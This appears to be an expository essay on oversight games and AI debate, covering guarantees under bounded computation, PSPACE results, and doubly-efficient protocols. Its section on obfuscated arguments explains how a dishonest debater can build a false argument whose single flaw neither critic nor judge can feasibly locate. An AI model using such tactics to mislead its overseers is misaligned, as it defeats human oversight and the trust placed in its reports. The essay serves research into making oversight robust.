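# Oversight games between players with limited computation

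## Oversight games and their first guarantees

In an oversight game, the rules and rewards let a weaker judge get correct answers from stronger players. Complexity theorists have studied such games since the 1970s, asking how a party with little computing power can check the claims of parties with much more. AI researchers took them up because of a practical problem they call scalable oversight. People train AI systems partly by rating their work, and the ratings lose their value once the work is too long or difficult for a person to check.

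The best-known proposal is debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggests that two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a person then decides which gave the most true and useful information. The paper supports the idea with a theorem that covers a very large class of problems. The theorem assumes that the players have unlimited computation, which no real system has, and much of the later theory concerns what happens to the guarantee without that assumption.

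### The parts of the game

An oversight game has a question, one or more players, messages, a judge and rewards. Suppose a company uses one AI system to write code and another to criticise it. The question is whether a large change to the code does what it should. The players are the author, which claims that it does, and the critic, which looks for a fault. The judge is a human reviewer who has time to check one line.

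*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how the messages in such a dispute might run. The critic claims that a certain function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The author answers by tracing the function on that input, step by step. The critic picks out a call to an outside library and claims that the library behaves differently. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the production system runs another version. The reviewer can then settle the dispute by looking up which version the production system runs, without having to understand the rest of the change.

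The rewards are zero-sum, so each player gains what the other loses, and training pushes each system towards messages that win. In the 2018 version, both players state an answer at the start and may choose the same one, so the rules don't force either player to lie.

The full reason for a verdict is a tree of every possible claim and reply, which is far too big to show to anyone. A debate follows one path through this tree. That path is good evidence about the whole tree only if each player chose its best move at every fork. Otherwise, the critic may have lost without raising an objection that would have won. Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

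### What the guarantees promise

To prove anything, theorists need a mathematical model of the judge. Most use a judgement oracle, which treats human judgement as a black box that answers single questions. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) lets both the players and the judge query the oracle. A player's query represents the AI system predicting, from its training, what a person would answer, while a judge's query represents asking an actual person. Only the judge's queries take human time, so theorists work hardest to limit those.

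Modelling judgement as a black box limits how it can be checked. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that complexity theory's main theorems about checking a single powerful prover become false once a computation may consult a black box. Efficient checking becomes possible again if two provers compete, which is a good reason to include a critic.

The guarantee has two parts. Completeness means that an honest player with a correct claim wins, and soundness means that a false claim loses, or earns less, whatever its defender does. The 2023 formal version fixes two probabilities, *c* above one half and *s* below it. If the claim is true, the honest defender convinces the judge with probability at least *c* against any opponent. If it is false, no defender facing the honest critic convinces the judge with probability above *s*. Without randomness, *c* is 1 and *s* is 0. Otherwise, repeating the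 debate and taking the majority verdict can bring the gap between *c* and *s* as close to 1 as needed.

A simple protocol called cross-examination illustrates both properties. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses it for circuits, which are programs written as networks of elementary logic gates with two inputs each. The author writes down the output of every gate. The critic either accepts the record or points to one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs, and the judge checks only that gate. If the author's answer is right, an honest record contains no such gate, so the critic has nothing to point to, which gives completeness. If the answer is wrong, any record that leads to it must contain at least one faulty gate, and an honest critic points to it, which gives soundness. For a circuit of *m* gates, the judge reads at most log₂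 *m* + 3 bits: the critic's pointer, the gate's output and its two inputs. For about a million gates, this is 23 bits.

The reviewer who can check only one line is therefore in a better position than she seems. The critic may have to recompute a million gates to find the bad one, but has enough computation to do so here.

### Three notions of best play

Guarantees of this kind depend on how the players choose their strategies, which game theory models in several ways. The payoffs below come from *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016), which labels the moves only Up, Down, Left and Right. The labels here adapt the example to the author and the critic. Each cell lists the author's payoff first. Unlike a debate, this game is not zero-sum.

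| | Critic checks everything | Critic spot-checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Author cuts corners** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Author works carefully** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

A strategy is dominant if it is best whatever the other player does. The author's dominant strategy is to cut corners, which earns 1 instead of 0 against a full check and 3 instead of 2 against a spot-check. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Since the author will cut corners, the critic does better to check everything. This is the only Nash equilibrium, and each player gets 1.

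In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits first and the other chooses its best reply. If the author can commit to careful work, the critic's best reply is to spot-check, and the author gets 2. A promise alone would fail, because the critic knows the author would gain by breaking it. The author can do better by committing to work carefully with a probability slightly above one half. The critic still prefers to spot-check, and the author's average payoff approaches 2.5.

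Conitzer also notes that in two-player zero-sum games the Nash and Stackelberg strategies coincide, provided that players may randomise. Debate is zero-sum, but the distinction still matters once we account for how much computation a strategy takes. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, prove a strong form of soundness, in which a single honest strategy for the critic beats every dishonest author with overwhelming probability. No other strategy can do appreciably better, so honesty is dominant. The prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues has a weaker, Stackelberg form of soundness, in which for each dishonest author there is a critic that wins, but the critic may depend on the author. The proof constructs the critic by playing the author against itself, so the author's strategy must be fixed first. Li and colleagues add that training towards dominant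 strategies is much more stable in practice. That is plausible, but their proofs concern the game, not training.

Training also means playing many rounds, and the usual measure of success is regret, the gap between a player's total loss and that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. If both players' average regret per round shrinks towards zero in a repeated zero-sum game, their play, averaged over time, approaches an equilibrium. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) recall this classic result in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*.

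### Debate and PSPACE

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They proved that for every problem in PSPACE, there is such a judge for which optimal play gives the right answer in a debate of polynomially many statements.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play. Another is counting the primes up to a very large number, since a computer can check the candidates one at a time and keep only a running total. The obvious method for either problem can take exponentially many steps.

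The number of messages in a debate determines which problems the judge can settle. With no messages, the judge answers alone and can settle only problems in P, which a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. With one message, the author may offer evidence, and the claim holds if there is some evidence that the judge accepts. This gives the class NP, of problems whose solutions are easy to check. With two messages, the critic can reply, and the claim holds if there is a move by the author such that for every reply by the critic, the judge accepts. In the code case, this means there is a patch such that for every test input the critic can name, the patched program gives the right output. Each further message adds another "there is" or "for every". Any fixed number of messages reaches a fixed level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number may grow polynomially with the length of the question,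 the resulting class is PSPACE.

That last step, the surprising one, is much older than AI debate. In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer studied a machine with two kinds of branching step. At an existential step the machine accepts if at least one continuation accepts, and at a universal step it accepts only if all of them do. Their two-part proof shows that such machines, running in polynomial time, solve exactly the problems in PSPACE.

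The first half shows that polynomial debates can decide only problems in PSPACE. A computer can find the winner of a game of *T* moves by searching the tree of all possible plays one branch at a time. It has to remember only the current position and the path that led there, so the memory it needs grows with *T*, while the number of branches grows exponentially.

The second half turns a computation with limited memory into a game. A computation that uses *S* bits of memory can be in at most roughly 2^*S* different states, so it either finishes within that many steps or repeats forever. Alice claims that it runs from its starting state to the answer "yes", and she states what the memory holds at the halfway point. If her claim is false, at least one of the two halves is false, and Bob names it. Alice states the midpoint of that half, Bob chooses again, and after *S* rounds they disagree about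 a single step, which the judge checks. The logical form is "there is a midpoint such that for each half, the half is correct", repeated *S* times. With 1,000 bits of memory, the computation may run for 2^1000 steps, but the debate takes about 1,000 rounds and Alice writes about a million bits.

Irving and colleagues use the same halving to check a count of primes. Alice states how many primes there are up to some bound and how many lie in the lower half. Bob says which half she has miscounted, and they repeat this on that half until one number remains. The judge does some addition and subtraction, then tests whether that number is prime.

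Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, states the older result in the language of debate: polynomial-time debates before a bounded verifier decide PSPACE and nothing else. The judge need not even read the whole exchange. Brown-Cohen and colleagues in 2026 applied cross-examination to the judge's own computation, with one player writing it out and the other pointing to an error, and so cut the judge's reading to a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the question's length. (Strictly, their result concerns PSPACE/poly, a slightly larger class that allows some extra help for each length of question.)

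### Where unlimited computation enters

The analysis so far counts only the judge's work, but the players' work in the halving debate is enormous. An honest Alice must know what the memory holds after 2^999 steps, and in general the only known way to find out is to run the computation that far. Bob needs the same knowledge to tell which half is false. If he guesses, he may have only an even chance in each round, and over 1,000 rounds his chance of arriving at the false step can be as low as one in 2^1000. Counting primes takes less work, but the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite still needs about 2^(*n*/2) steps for numbers of *n* bits, or roughly 10^15 steps at 100 bits.

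Better engineering is unlikely to remove the difficulty for PSPACE as a whole. The lecture slides of the University of Oxford's *Computational Complexity* (2022) give the example of Geography, in which two players take turns pushing a token along the arrows of a network. No arrow may be used twice, and a player who cannot move loses. Deciding whether the first player has a winning strategy is PSPACE-complete, meaning that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. If a program could quickly find a winning move whenever one exists, it could play both sides of a game of Geography, and the winner would be the player with a winning strategy. This would decide the question in polynomial time, so PSPACE would equal P, which hardly any complexity theorist believes.

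Irving and colleagues acknowledged that their complexity results were analogies. They allowed the players arbitrary computing power and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. Their one experiment used a game small enough to search. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing six pixels between them to a judge that saw nothing else. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% of the time with debate. But the debaters had full access to the judge and tried 10,000 simulated continuations before every move. A search like this would come nowhere near covering the possible arguments about a large body of code.

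"There is a move such that for every reply" means that a winning strategy exists, but Lechner and colleagues object that this doesn't guarantee anyone can find it. An honest player must find the winning move at every turn, while a dishonest one may need only what researchers call an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw neither side can feasibly locate. The theorem does not settle whether an honest player with realistic computing power can still win, or on which problems.

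## What it means for a player to have bounded computation

Theorists have defined "realistic computing power" in four ways. Each changes what counts as a best reply, and some can leave a game with no equilibrium.

| Meaning | What the player may use | A best reply is the best of |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute limit | Any strategy that fits within a fixed amount of time or memory | The strategies within the limit |
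| Price | Any program, but the player pays for its computation | All programs, after subtracting their costs |
| Relative limit | Any small circuit whose gates may call the opponent's strategy | Those circuits |
| Fixed class | Any strategy in a given set, such as neural networks of one architecture and size | The strategies in the set |

### Absolute limits

The classic example of an absolute limit is a limit on memory in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players either cooperate or defect. Suppose that each gets 3 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets −5. A player then scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does. If the game lasts a known number of rounds *T*, both players will defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. In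 every equilibrium both players defect in every round, although people in experiments often cooperate.

*Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Neyman, 1985) shows that a limit on memory can change this. It models each player as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The machine's current state determines its move, and its current state and the other player's move determine its next state. The machine's size is its number of states.

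A machine facing a cooperative opponent can cooperate until round *T* and then defect only if it counts the rounds. Counting them takes *T* states, because a machine that returned to an earlier state would repeat its earlier moves. A machine with fewer states can't carry out the last-round defection that starts the backward reasoning.

Neyman's theorem also covers larger machines. His survey *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* states that, for any whole number *k*, if the game is long enough and both machines have between *T*^(1/*k*) and *T*^*k* states, there is an equilibrium in which the average payoff per round is within 1/*k* of the payoff from full cooperation. The limit may therefore be far above *T*, but once the machines are exponentially large in *T*, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as with no limit. Cooperation is only one of the possible outcomes. Neyman's later paper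 *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* shows that, under similar limits, the equilibrium payoffs of long two-player games come to fill the set of feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it can secure for itself.

Debate is zero-sum, so matching pennies is a closer comparison. Each player shows heads or tails, and the first player wins a point if the coins match and loses one if they don't. Neyman reports a theorem by Ben-Porath about endless repetitions of such games between machines of unequal size. The smaller machine can follow a randomly chosen sequence of moves that repeats after *m* rounds, where *m* is its number of states. A larger machine can exploit this only by working out which sequence it faces, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with *m*. If the larger machine's size grows more slowly than any exponential in *m*, the smaller machine's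 average score stays close to zero. With somewhat more than 2^*m* states, the larger machine eventually wins almost every round. This is encouraging for a weaker player, but matching pennies contains no difficult question, so extra size helps only to predict the opponent. A stronger debater may also know more about the subject.

An equilibrium always exists when the number of states is bounded. The bound allows only finitely many different machines, and Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium for any finite game if the players may choose their machines at random. A best reply is the best machine within the limit.

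The drawback of a fixed time limit is its sharp cutoff. Fortnow and Santhanam (2009), in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, imagine a player who has 100 seconds to solve a problem and needs 101. The missing second decides the game in the model, although it would hardly matter in real life.

### A price on computation

Halpern and Pass's *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) removes the cutoff on computation by making a player's payoff depend on both its program's move and the resources the program uses. Each player can choose any computer program. *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008), also by Halpern and Pass, had already presented the main examples.

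In one example, a single player sees a large odd number and must say whether it is prime. A right answer pays $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining to answer pays $1. If computation is free, the player should always work out the answer. Suppose instead that the number has about 100 binary digits and that running any test costs the equivalent of $2. The player then nets nothing by testing and $1 by declining. Guessing "composite" without a test would be right about 97% of the time but would lose about $27 on average. The best choice is to decline, even though fast tests for primality exist. An honest player may therefore decline to answer a question that it is able to answer.

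The example also shows that a best reply can depend on when the player chooses it. Before the player sees the number, the best program always declines. For any particular prime, however, the best program prints "prime" without computing anything, but nobody could pick that program without already knowing the answer.

Penalizing memory use explains cooperation more simply than Neyman's account does. Halpern and Pass, whose payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma appear above, consider tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. If each player is shown that move, tit for tat needs no memory. Without the penalty, the best reply to tit for tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 2 but requires memory to count the rounds. If payoffs lose 10% of their value each round, the gain after 100 rounds is worth about 0.00005, so even a tiny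 penalty outweighs it. Defecting earlier needs no counting, but it gains 2 and then loses at least 6 in the next round. Tit for tat is therefore an equilibrium.

Small changes in the penalty for computation can reverse such conclusions. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite automata play the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, studied players who choose machines to maximise their average payoff and, among equally good machines, prefer the one with the fewest states. He required each machine to remain optimal at every stage, and found that cooperation could not be the outcome even if the game went on for ever. More generally, Halpern and Pass acknowledge that a theorist can make almost any computable strategy dominant by choosing suitable penalties. A model with such penalties therefore predicts something only if there is independent evidence about them.

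### Why an equilibrium can fail to exist

Rock-paper-scissors normally has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players choose each move with probability one third. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Halpern and Pass subtract 1 from a player's score if their program always makes the same move, and 2 if it randomises. The game then has no Nash equilibrium.

1. Suppose that some pair of programs is an equilibrium and that the first player's program randomises. Its average winnings are a weighted average of what its individual moves would win against the second player's program. At least one of these moves must do as well as the average. By always playing that move, the first player wins at least as much and pays 1 less. The original program was therefore not a best reply.
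2. The same argument applies to the second player, so in an equilibrium both players must use fixed moves.
3. If the two fixed moves tie, either player can switch to the move that beats the other's and gain 1. If one move beats the other, the loser can switch to the move that beats the winner's and gain 2. Switching costs nothing, since all fixed moves have the same price.
4. Every pair of programs therefore gives at least one player a reason to change.

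The proof works for any extra penalty on randomness, however small. There can also be no exact equilibrium when randomness has no penalty of its own. Suppose that a program is penalized only for steps after the first 10,000. A program that tosses fair coins and stops within *t* steps can produce only probabilities that are whole multiples of 1/2^*t*. One third is not such a multiple, so no program with a time limit can give three options equal chances, and there is again no exact equilibrium.

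This second failure is harmless in practice. A player can toss two coins, assign three of the four outcomes to the three moves, and toss both again if the fourth comes up. If the player gives up after 10,000 tosses and plays rock, the chance of each move differs from one third by less than one in 2^10,000. Neither player could gain more than a negligible amount by changing strategy.

Halpern and Pass also prove that an equilibrium exists if randomising carries no penalty, the sets of basic programs and possible inputs are finite, and the payoffs are computable. Each player then chooses from a finite list of programs, and the payoffs already include the penalties for computation, so Nash's theorem applies.

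Whether an equilibrium exists also depends on the kind of equilibrium. In the version with charges of 1 and 2, suppose the first player must commit to a program before the second chooses. If the first commits to rock, the second replies with paper, and the first ends with −2, from a loss of 1 and a charge of 1. Committing to play each move with equal probability also gives −2, since the average result is a tie and the charge is 2. No other commitment does better, so the game has a Stackelberg equilibrium even though it has no Nash equilibrium.

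All these examples leave out the computation a player needs to find out which program is best. Halpern and Pass count only the computation used to run the program, which they say suits players with enough experience to know how the programs behave. An AI system would have to get that experience from training, which may be the part that takes the most computation.

### The factoring game

Whether a bounded player can win may depend on an unsolved question about computation. In the factoring game, Alice sends Bob a whole number and Bob tries to find its prime factors. The winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1. With unlimited computation, Bob always wins by trying every possible factor. In practice, one would expect Alice to win by sending a very large number.

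Fortnow and Santhanam model bounded computation by shrinking each player's payoff with every step of computation. After *t* steps, Alice keeps a fraction (1 − ε)^*t* of her payoff and Bob keeps (1 − δ)^*t* of his. A smaller ε or δ represents a more patient player or a faster computer. Fortnow and Santhanam set δ = ε^*c* with *c* usually above 1, which gives Bob an advantage.

Suppose that ε is one in a million and *c* is 2. Alice sends a random number of about 50,000 binary digits. If writing each digit takes one step, she loses about 5% of her payoff. Bob can give up immediately and keep 1. Factoring is better for him only if he finishes within about 7 × 10^11 steps, because after that his discounted prize of 2 is worth less than 1. If no algorithm is fast enough, giving up is his best reply.

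The theorems describe what happens as both rates approach zero, which represents computers getting faster. A pair of programs is a uniform equilibrium if neither player can switch to another fixed program and make a gain that persists in this limit. If factoring is easy on average, Bob gets 2 and Alice gets 1 in every uniform equilibrium. If factoring is hard on average, there is also a uniform equilibrium in which Alice gets 2 and Bob gets 1.

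Even in the hard case, there is still an equilibrium in which Bob wins, where Alice sends 2 because Bob's program would factor anything she sent, however long it took. Bob would lose nearly his whole payoff by factoring a huge number, so the threat is not very believable. Fortnow and Santhanam argue that Alice, who moves first, would naturally choose the equilibrium that favours her, but they leave a formal rule for excluding the other one to future work.

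The result also depends on which replies Bob may consider. If he may choose a different program for each discount rate, he can use one that quickly looks up the factors of any number Alice might send in a built-in table, and Alice's advantage disappears. But the table would need exponentially many entries, so nobody could build it. If the size of Bob's program may grow only polynomially, Alice's winning equilibrium returns, unless polynomial-size circuits can factor a substantial share of numbers. Penalizing running time alone therefore does not limit Bob to feasible replies.

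Discounting preserves equilibria better than penalizing randomness does. For finite games such as rock-paper-scissors, every ordinary Nash equilibrium survives in the limit, because players may choose between programs at random without penalty. Discounting can also create equilibria. If two players each name a whole number and the larger one wins, there is normally no equilibrium, since each can always name a larger number. With discounting, there is an equilibrium in which both players spend so long writing out enormous numbers that their payoffs fall to zero.

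### Fixed classes of strategies

An absolute limit restricts a player's resources, while a fixed class specifies the strategies themselves. A strategy that needs few resources can still fall outside a fixed class. For example, a machine that cooperates until its opponent has defected twice and then defects for ever needs only three states. But this strategy is unavailable to the class of players that remember only the last 100 rounds, because the first defection may have happened earlier.

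Brown-Cohen and colleagues' work on prover-estimator debate gives large language models of a certain architecture and size as an example of such a class. If the classes are finite, a Nash equilibrium exists in random mixtures of their members, although a single network of limited size may not be able to play such a mixture. A Stackelberg equilibrium exists even without mixtures, since each side has only finitely many strategies to compare. A best reply is only the best in the class, so a class of weak critics may have an equilibrium in which nobody notices a false claim.

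### Limits relative to the opponent

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also define Bob's class of strategies in terms of Alice's. They start with any class of strategies for Alice, who makes the claims. Bob, who responds, may use any circuit up to a certain size, and each gate may call one of Alice's strategies as a subroutine. The size limit does not depend on how hard Alice's claims are to settle. Both classes remain finite, so a Stackelberg equilibrium still exists. In it, Bob replies with the best of these circuits, and Alice chooses the best strategy in her original class.

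Debate theorists have used this kind of limit since 2025 because of obfuscated arguments. Suppose Alice multiplies two large primes and claims that the result is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. Both players can use a fast test to see that the result is not prime, but to win an older kind of debate, Bob must name a range that contains a factor, so he is back in the factoring game. If both players have the same absolute limit, Alice can choose primes just large enough that Bob can't find the factors within it. If players instead lose utility for the computation they use, Bob may do best to give up.

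With a relative limit, theorists ask whether Bob can win without doing much more work than Alice. In the older debate he can't, because Alice can use little computation to make an argument that forces him into an infeasible search. Theorists don't need to know which questions are hard before looking for rules under which he can win within this limit. The limit applies only where it is needed, so when Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice wins, they allow Bob any amount of computation.

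A relative limit does not determine how much a debate costs in dollars. If Bob's circuit calls Alice's model a million times, his side of the debate costs $10,000 at one cent per call and $10 million at $10 per call. The theorem applies equally to both cases. The guarantee for honest claims also assumes that Alice's class contains a strategy that can answer every sub-claim correctly, however much that strategy costs to run.

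Finding Bob's strategy takes additional computation, which the theorem does not bound. The proof constructs his circuit by repeatedly correcting its errors, but each correction requires the true answers, which can take exponential computation to obtain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that this procedure "cannot be run". They prove that a small enough circuit exists, but training would have to find one by other means.

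## The extra computation that honest debaters may need

An honest player may need more computation to win than its dishonest opponent uses. Cross-examination keeps the difference small, because an honest critic who recomputes the value of every gate does about as much work as the author who wrote those values out. Under other rules, the honest player may need astronomically more computation than the liar. Training would then tend to reward lying, even if an honest winning strategy exists in principle.

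### Recursive debate

Cross-examination requires Alice to write out every step of her argument in a form that a person could judge. This can take far more computation than finding the answer. An experienced programmer may see at a glance that a loop will end, but proving it to someone who can't program could take pages.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 follow-up to the work on doubly-efficient debate, models this difference with two oracles. One answers questions that people can judge, and the other answers a larger set that AI systems can settle, perhaps with shortcuts learned in training. Either may answer "I don't know".

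Suppose that Alice can solve a problem in 1,000 steps of her own, and that justifying each of them to a person takes another 1,000 steps. The full argument then has a million steps. In a recursive debate, she writes out only the parts that Bob challenges:

1. Alice writes out her own 1,000 steps.
2. Bob points to one that he says is wrong.
3. Alice writes out the 1,000 human-checkable steps that justify it.
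4. Bob points to one of those.
5. The judge checks that step, asking a person at most one question.

Alice writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. More generally, with *k* levels of 1,000 steps each, she writes 1,000 × *k* steps instead of the 1,000^*k* in the full argument.

All of this depends on Bob choosing the right step to challenge. Alice may build her argument from questions that neither player knows the answer to, and answer them all confidently. If exactly one of her answers is wrong, Bob can't tell which. To be sure of finding it, he would have to make her expand all 1,000 steps, and the argument would again be a million steps long.

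### A flaw that nobody can find

An argument like this is obfuscated, and putting numbers into the factoring example shows how cheap one can be.

Let *x* be 795,360,821,677. If *x* were prime, dividing 2^(*x* − 1) by *x* would leave a remainder of 1. A computer can find the remainder with about 40 squarings. The remainder is not 1, so *x* is composite, but the test does not identify its factors.

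Alice nevertheless claims that *x* is prime. A composite number always has a factor no larger than its square root. The square root of *x* is about 891,830, so Alice only needs to rule out factors below a million. She divides this range into ten intervals of 100,000 numbers and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob challenges one interval, Alice divides it into ten smaller ones, and they repeat the process. After six rounds one number remains, and the judge checks whether it divides *x*.

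Only one number in the range, 611,953, is a factor. To reach it, Bob must choose the interval from 600,000 to 699,999, then the one from 610,000 to 619,999, and so on, in effect guessing the factor's six digits. If he challenges at random, he succeeds once in a million debates. In all the others, the judge checks a true statement and Alice wins with a false claim.

With a number this small, Bob could try every candidate. But each further round adds only ten claims to Alice's argument, while it multiplies the number of candidates by ten. RSA-2048, a number published as a factoring challenge, has 617 digits. Alice could argue that it is prime in 309 rounds with about 3,000 short claims, and random challenges would find the flaw about once in 10^309 debates. Some factoring methods are faster than trying every candidate, but no known method is fast enough for numbers of this size.

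Bob can still tell the judge that at least one of Alice's claims must be false. But as Barnes and Christiano explain in *Debate update* (2020), a dishonest Bob can say the same about a true argument. Both arguments are long, and checking a few steps is unlikely to tell the judge which one is true, because all the steps of the true argument are correct and so are almost all the steps of the false one. If the judge sides with Alice in such cases, obfuscated arguments win, but if the judge sides with Bob, long honest arguments lose.

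Barnes and Christiano do not think the factoring example itself would defeat debate. Bob could explain that testing for primality is easy and factoring is hard, so the failure to find a factor is no evidence that none exists. But they also give a recipe that doesn't depend on number theory and works for any false claim *F*.

Alice picks a statement *A* that neither player can settle, and argues that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*. Exactly one of these claims is false. If *A* is true, it does not imply *F*, because *F* is false. If *A* is false, it does imply *F*, because in formal logic a false statement implies anything. Alice can then defend each claim in the same way. To defend *A*, she picks another unsettled statement *B* and argues that *B* implies *A*, and that if *B* implies *A*, then *A* is true. Once she has defended both claims, only one of the four new claims is false. After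 20 rounds there are about a million claims, only one of which is false, and nobody knows which one it is.

The formal version looks suspicious because *A* can be unrelated to *F*. A skilled debater would choose sub-claims that sound relevant, each likely to be true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if her answer is wrong. After enough sub-claims, she is either defending something true or has made so many false assumptions that the false answer follows easily from them.

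### The debates with human players

Barnes and Christiano came across the problem while testing debate on people. Debaters argued about physics questions, such as how a ball on a string or a train on a circular track behaves, before judges who knew less physics. Judges recruited online were often inattentive, so the researchers added a screening test to find careful judges who would still find the questions hard. It admitted only people who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

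The early debates failed in ways that better rules could fix. Dishonest debaters avoided giving precise answers, so the researchers made both sides state explicit claims and objections. Debaters also used ambiguous words and later chose whichever meaning suited them. Researchers could save a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement and question the copy later. People can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point answered instead. Another trick was to steer the debate back to the same question endlessly, which the researchers stopped by deducting a little from debaters' scores for choosing where the debate went next.

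No rule change eliminated obfuscated arguments. The researchers believed they could construct a false argument for every physics question they had been studying, and that a judge could not tell these arguments from honest ones. When an argument was first being divided, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and checking every step seemed to be the only way to find it.

The honest arguments were long and fragile too. In the ones Barnes and Christiano published, about 30 steps covered less than half of the argument. On a single step the two sides differed by at most a few percentage points, with one side close to 100% and the other at 96%. A gap that small can still decide the debate, because if 30 independent steps each have a 96% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 29%. To side with the honest debater, judges often had to be at least 99% confident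 about a step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

This is good evidence that obfuscated arguments can arise in ordinary language as well as in cryptography, but weaker evidence about how often they would win. The post gives no win rates, and according to a reply in its comments, nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The debaters were also human, and AI systems may be better or worse at constructing such arguments.

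The problem is hard because expertise often doesn't come in the form of an argument. An expert who has solved many physics problems may correctly sense that one approach will be clean and another messy. To convince a layperson, the expert would have to give a much longer argument from simple principles, and might not be able to spot an error in such an argument. An AI system that learned its shortcuts from data could be in the same position.

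### Ways to avoid the search

Random checks work well on robust arguments, whose conclusions are wrong only if many steps are wrong. If a false conclusion requires errors in at least 10% of the steps, 50 random checks will find at least one error with a probability of about 99.5%. Arguments that are more sensitive to single errors need more checking. Prover-estimator debate relies on robustness and has Bob give probabilities for Alice's sub-claims instead of naming the false one.

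Another idea is to test whether Alice can do what she claims. In the factoring example, Bob could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice, which hasn't seen the debate, whether certain intervals contain a factor of the product. Bob knows the factors, so he can prove that a wrong answer is wrong. If the copy says it doesn't know, this suggests Alice had no basis for her confident answers about *x*.

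*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* calls such a planted problem a trapdoor and discusses where the idea fails. The copy must not be able to tell Bob's problem from a genuine one, or it will answer confidently only when that is safe. Some hard problems also can't be planted. In proof-of-work puzzles, the solver searches for an input that a scrambling function turns into a required output. With a suitable function, even producing one puzzle together with its solution is hard.

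The remaining option is to have Alice write the whole argument out. A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post proposed in the comments that both players write a complete argument in language the judge understands, and that each could then quote the other's unsupported sentences. The reply was that this works, but only for arguments short enough to write down. Debate between players with polynomial running time would then reach only MA, which is like NP except that the checker may use randomness. That is well short of the PSPACE of the original theorem, unless the two classes turn out to be equal. Doubly-efficient debate has this limit, but in exchange its honest players always have enough computation to win.

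### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debate protocol by the running time of the honest players, the running time of the judge and the number of queries the judge puts to people. The honest player must win within its time limit even against an opponent with unlimited time. A protocol is doubly efficient if the honest players' time is polynomial in the length of the question and the judge does far less work. The judge's time may grow at most in proportion to the length of the question and of a single query. The number of queries must grow more slowly than the length of the question, and ideally stays constant.

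The debate is about the result of a procedure that all sides know, which may be a computer program or a set of instructions in plain language. Some steps may call for a human judgement, such as whether a clause in a contract is ambiguous. If judgements are deterministic, so that the same question always gets the same answer, the protocol is cross-examination again, with the procedure's steps in place of gates. Alice writes down her prediction of each human judgement, and if Bob challenges one, the judge asks a person. Each honest player has to run the procedure only once, Alice to write her record and Bob to compare it with his own.

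In the theorems below, *T* is the number of steps in the procedure, *S* is the memory it uses and *l* is the length of a query to a person. *K* measures how sensitive the procedure is to small changes in human judgement. The entries show how the resources required grow, leaving out constant factors.

| Setting | Honest player's time | Judge's time | Judge's queries to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic judgement, halving debate | *T* log *T* | *S* log *T* | constant |
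| Deterministic judgement, cross-examination | *T* log *T* | *l* log *T* | constant |
| Varying judgement, cross-examination | *K*² *T* log *T* | *K*² + *l* log *T* | *K*² |

The PSPACE theorem relies on the halving debate. Honest play was infeasible there because the procedure could run for 2^1000 steps. If the number of steps *T* is only a million, honest play under the same rules takes little computation. Alice runs the procedure once and saves the states she will need. Bob reruns the disputed part in each round, and since that part halves every time, his total stays below two million steps.

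Writing everything out defeats obfuscation because Alice can no longer save herself work by leaving the hard part of an argument for Bob. In the factoring example, she would have to write down more than 10^300 divisions to argue that RSA-2048 is prime by ruling out every possible factor. The honest argument that it is composite takes about 2,000 squarings, which come to a few billion elementary steps when written out digit by digit. That is long, but a computer can easily do it.

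### When human judgements vary

People disagree, and the same person may give different answers on different days. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also consider judgements that come out "yes" with some probability. The procedure's own result then varies too, and Alice claims that it would be "yes" at least two thirds of the time. For each step of the procedure, the debate goes as follows:

1. Alice states the probability that the step comes out as "yes", given the steps before it.
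2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the result is no larger than Alice's probability, the step counts as "yes".
3. Bob may stop the debate if he thinks that her probability is wrong.
4. If he does, the judge puts the question to many people. Alice wins if the share who say "yes" is close to her probability, and otherwise Bob wins.

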